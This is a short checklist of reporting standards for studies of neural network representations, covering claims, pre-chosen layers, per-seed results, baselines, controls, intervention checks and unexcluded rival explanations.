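- State the claim in one sentence, and say whether it concerns a difference, a cause, an explanation or new inputs.
- Name the layers and measures chosen in advance, and list everything else tested.
- Give the result of every run, along with its seed, accuracy and training loss.
- Describe the reference inputs and how you turned each layer's activations into a matrix.
- Report the seed baseline and a control that matches the claim. For an effect of augmentation, this means trained networks without it.
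- Give the quantities behind any ratio, such as both distances in an invariance score.
- For an intervention, report its effect on ordinary inputs, the effect of a random change of similar size, and whether later units stayed within their normal range.
- Say which alterations and strengths you tested, and which of them were absent from training.
- Name the rival explanations you have not excluded.
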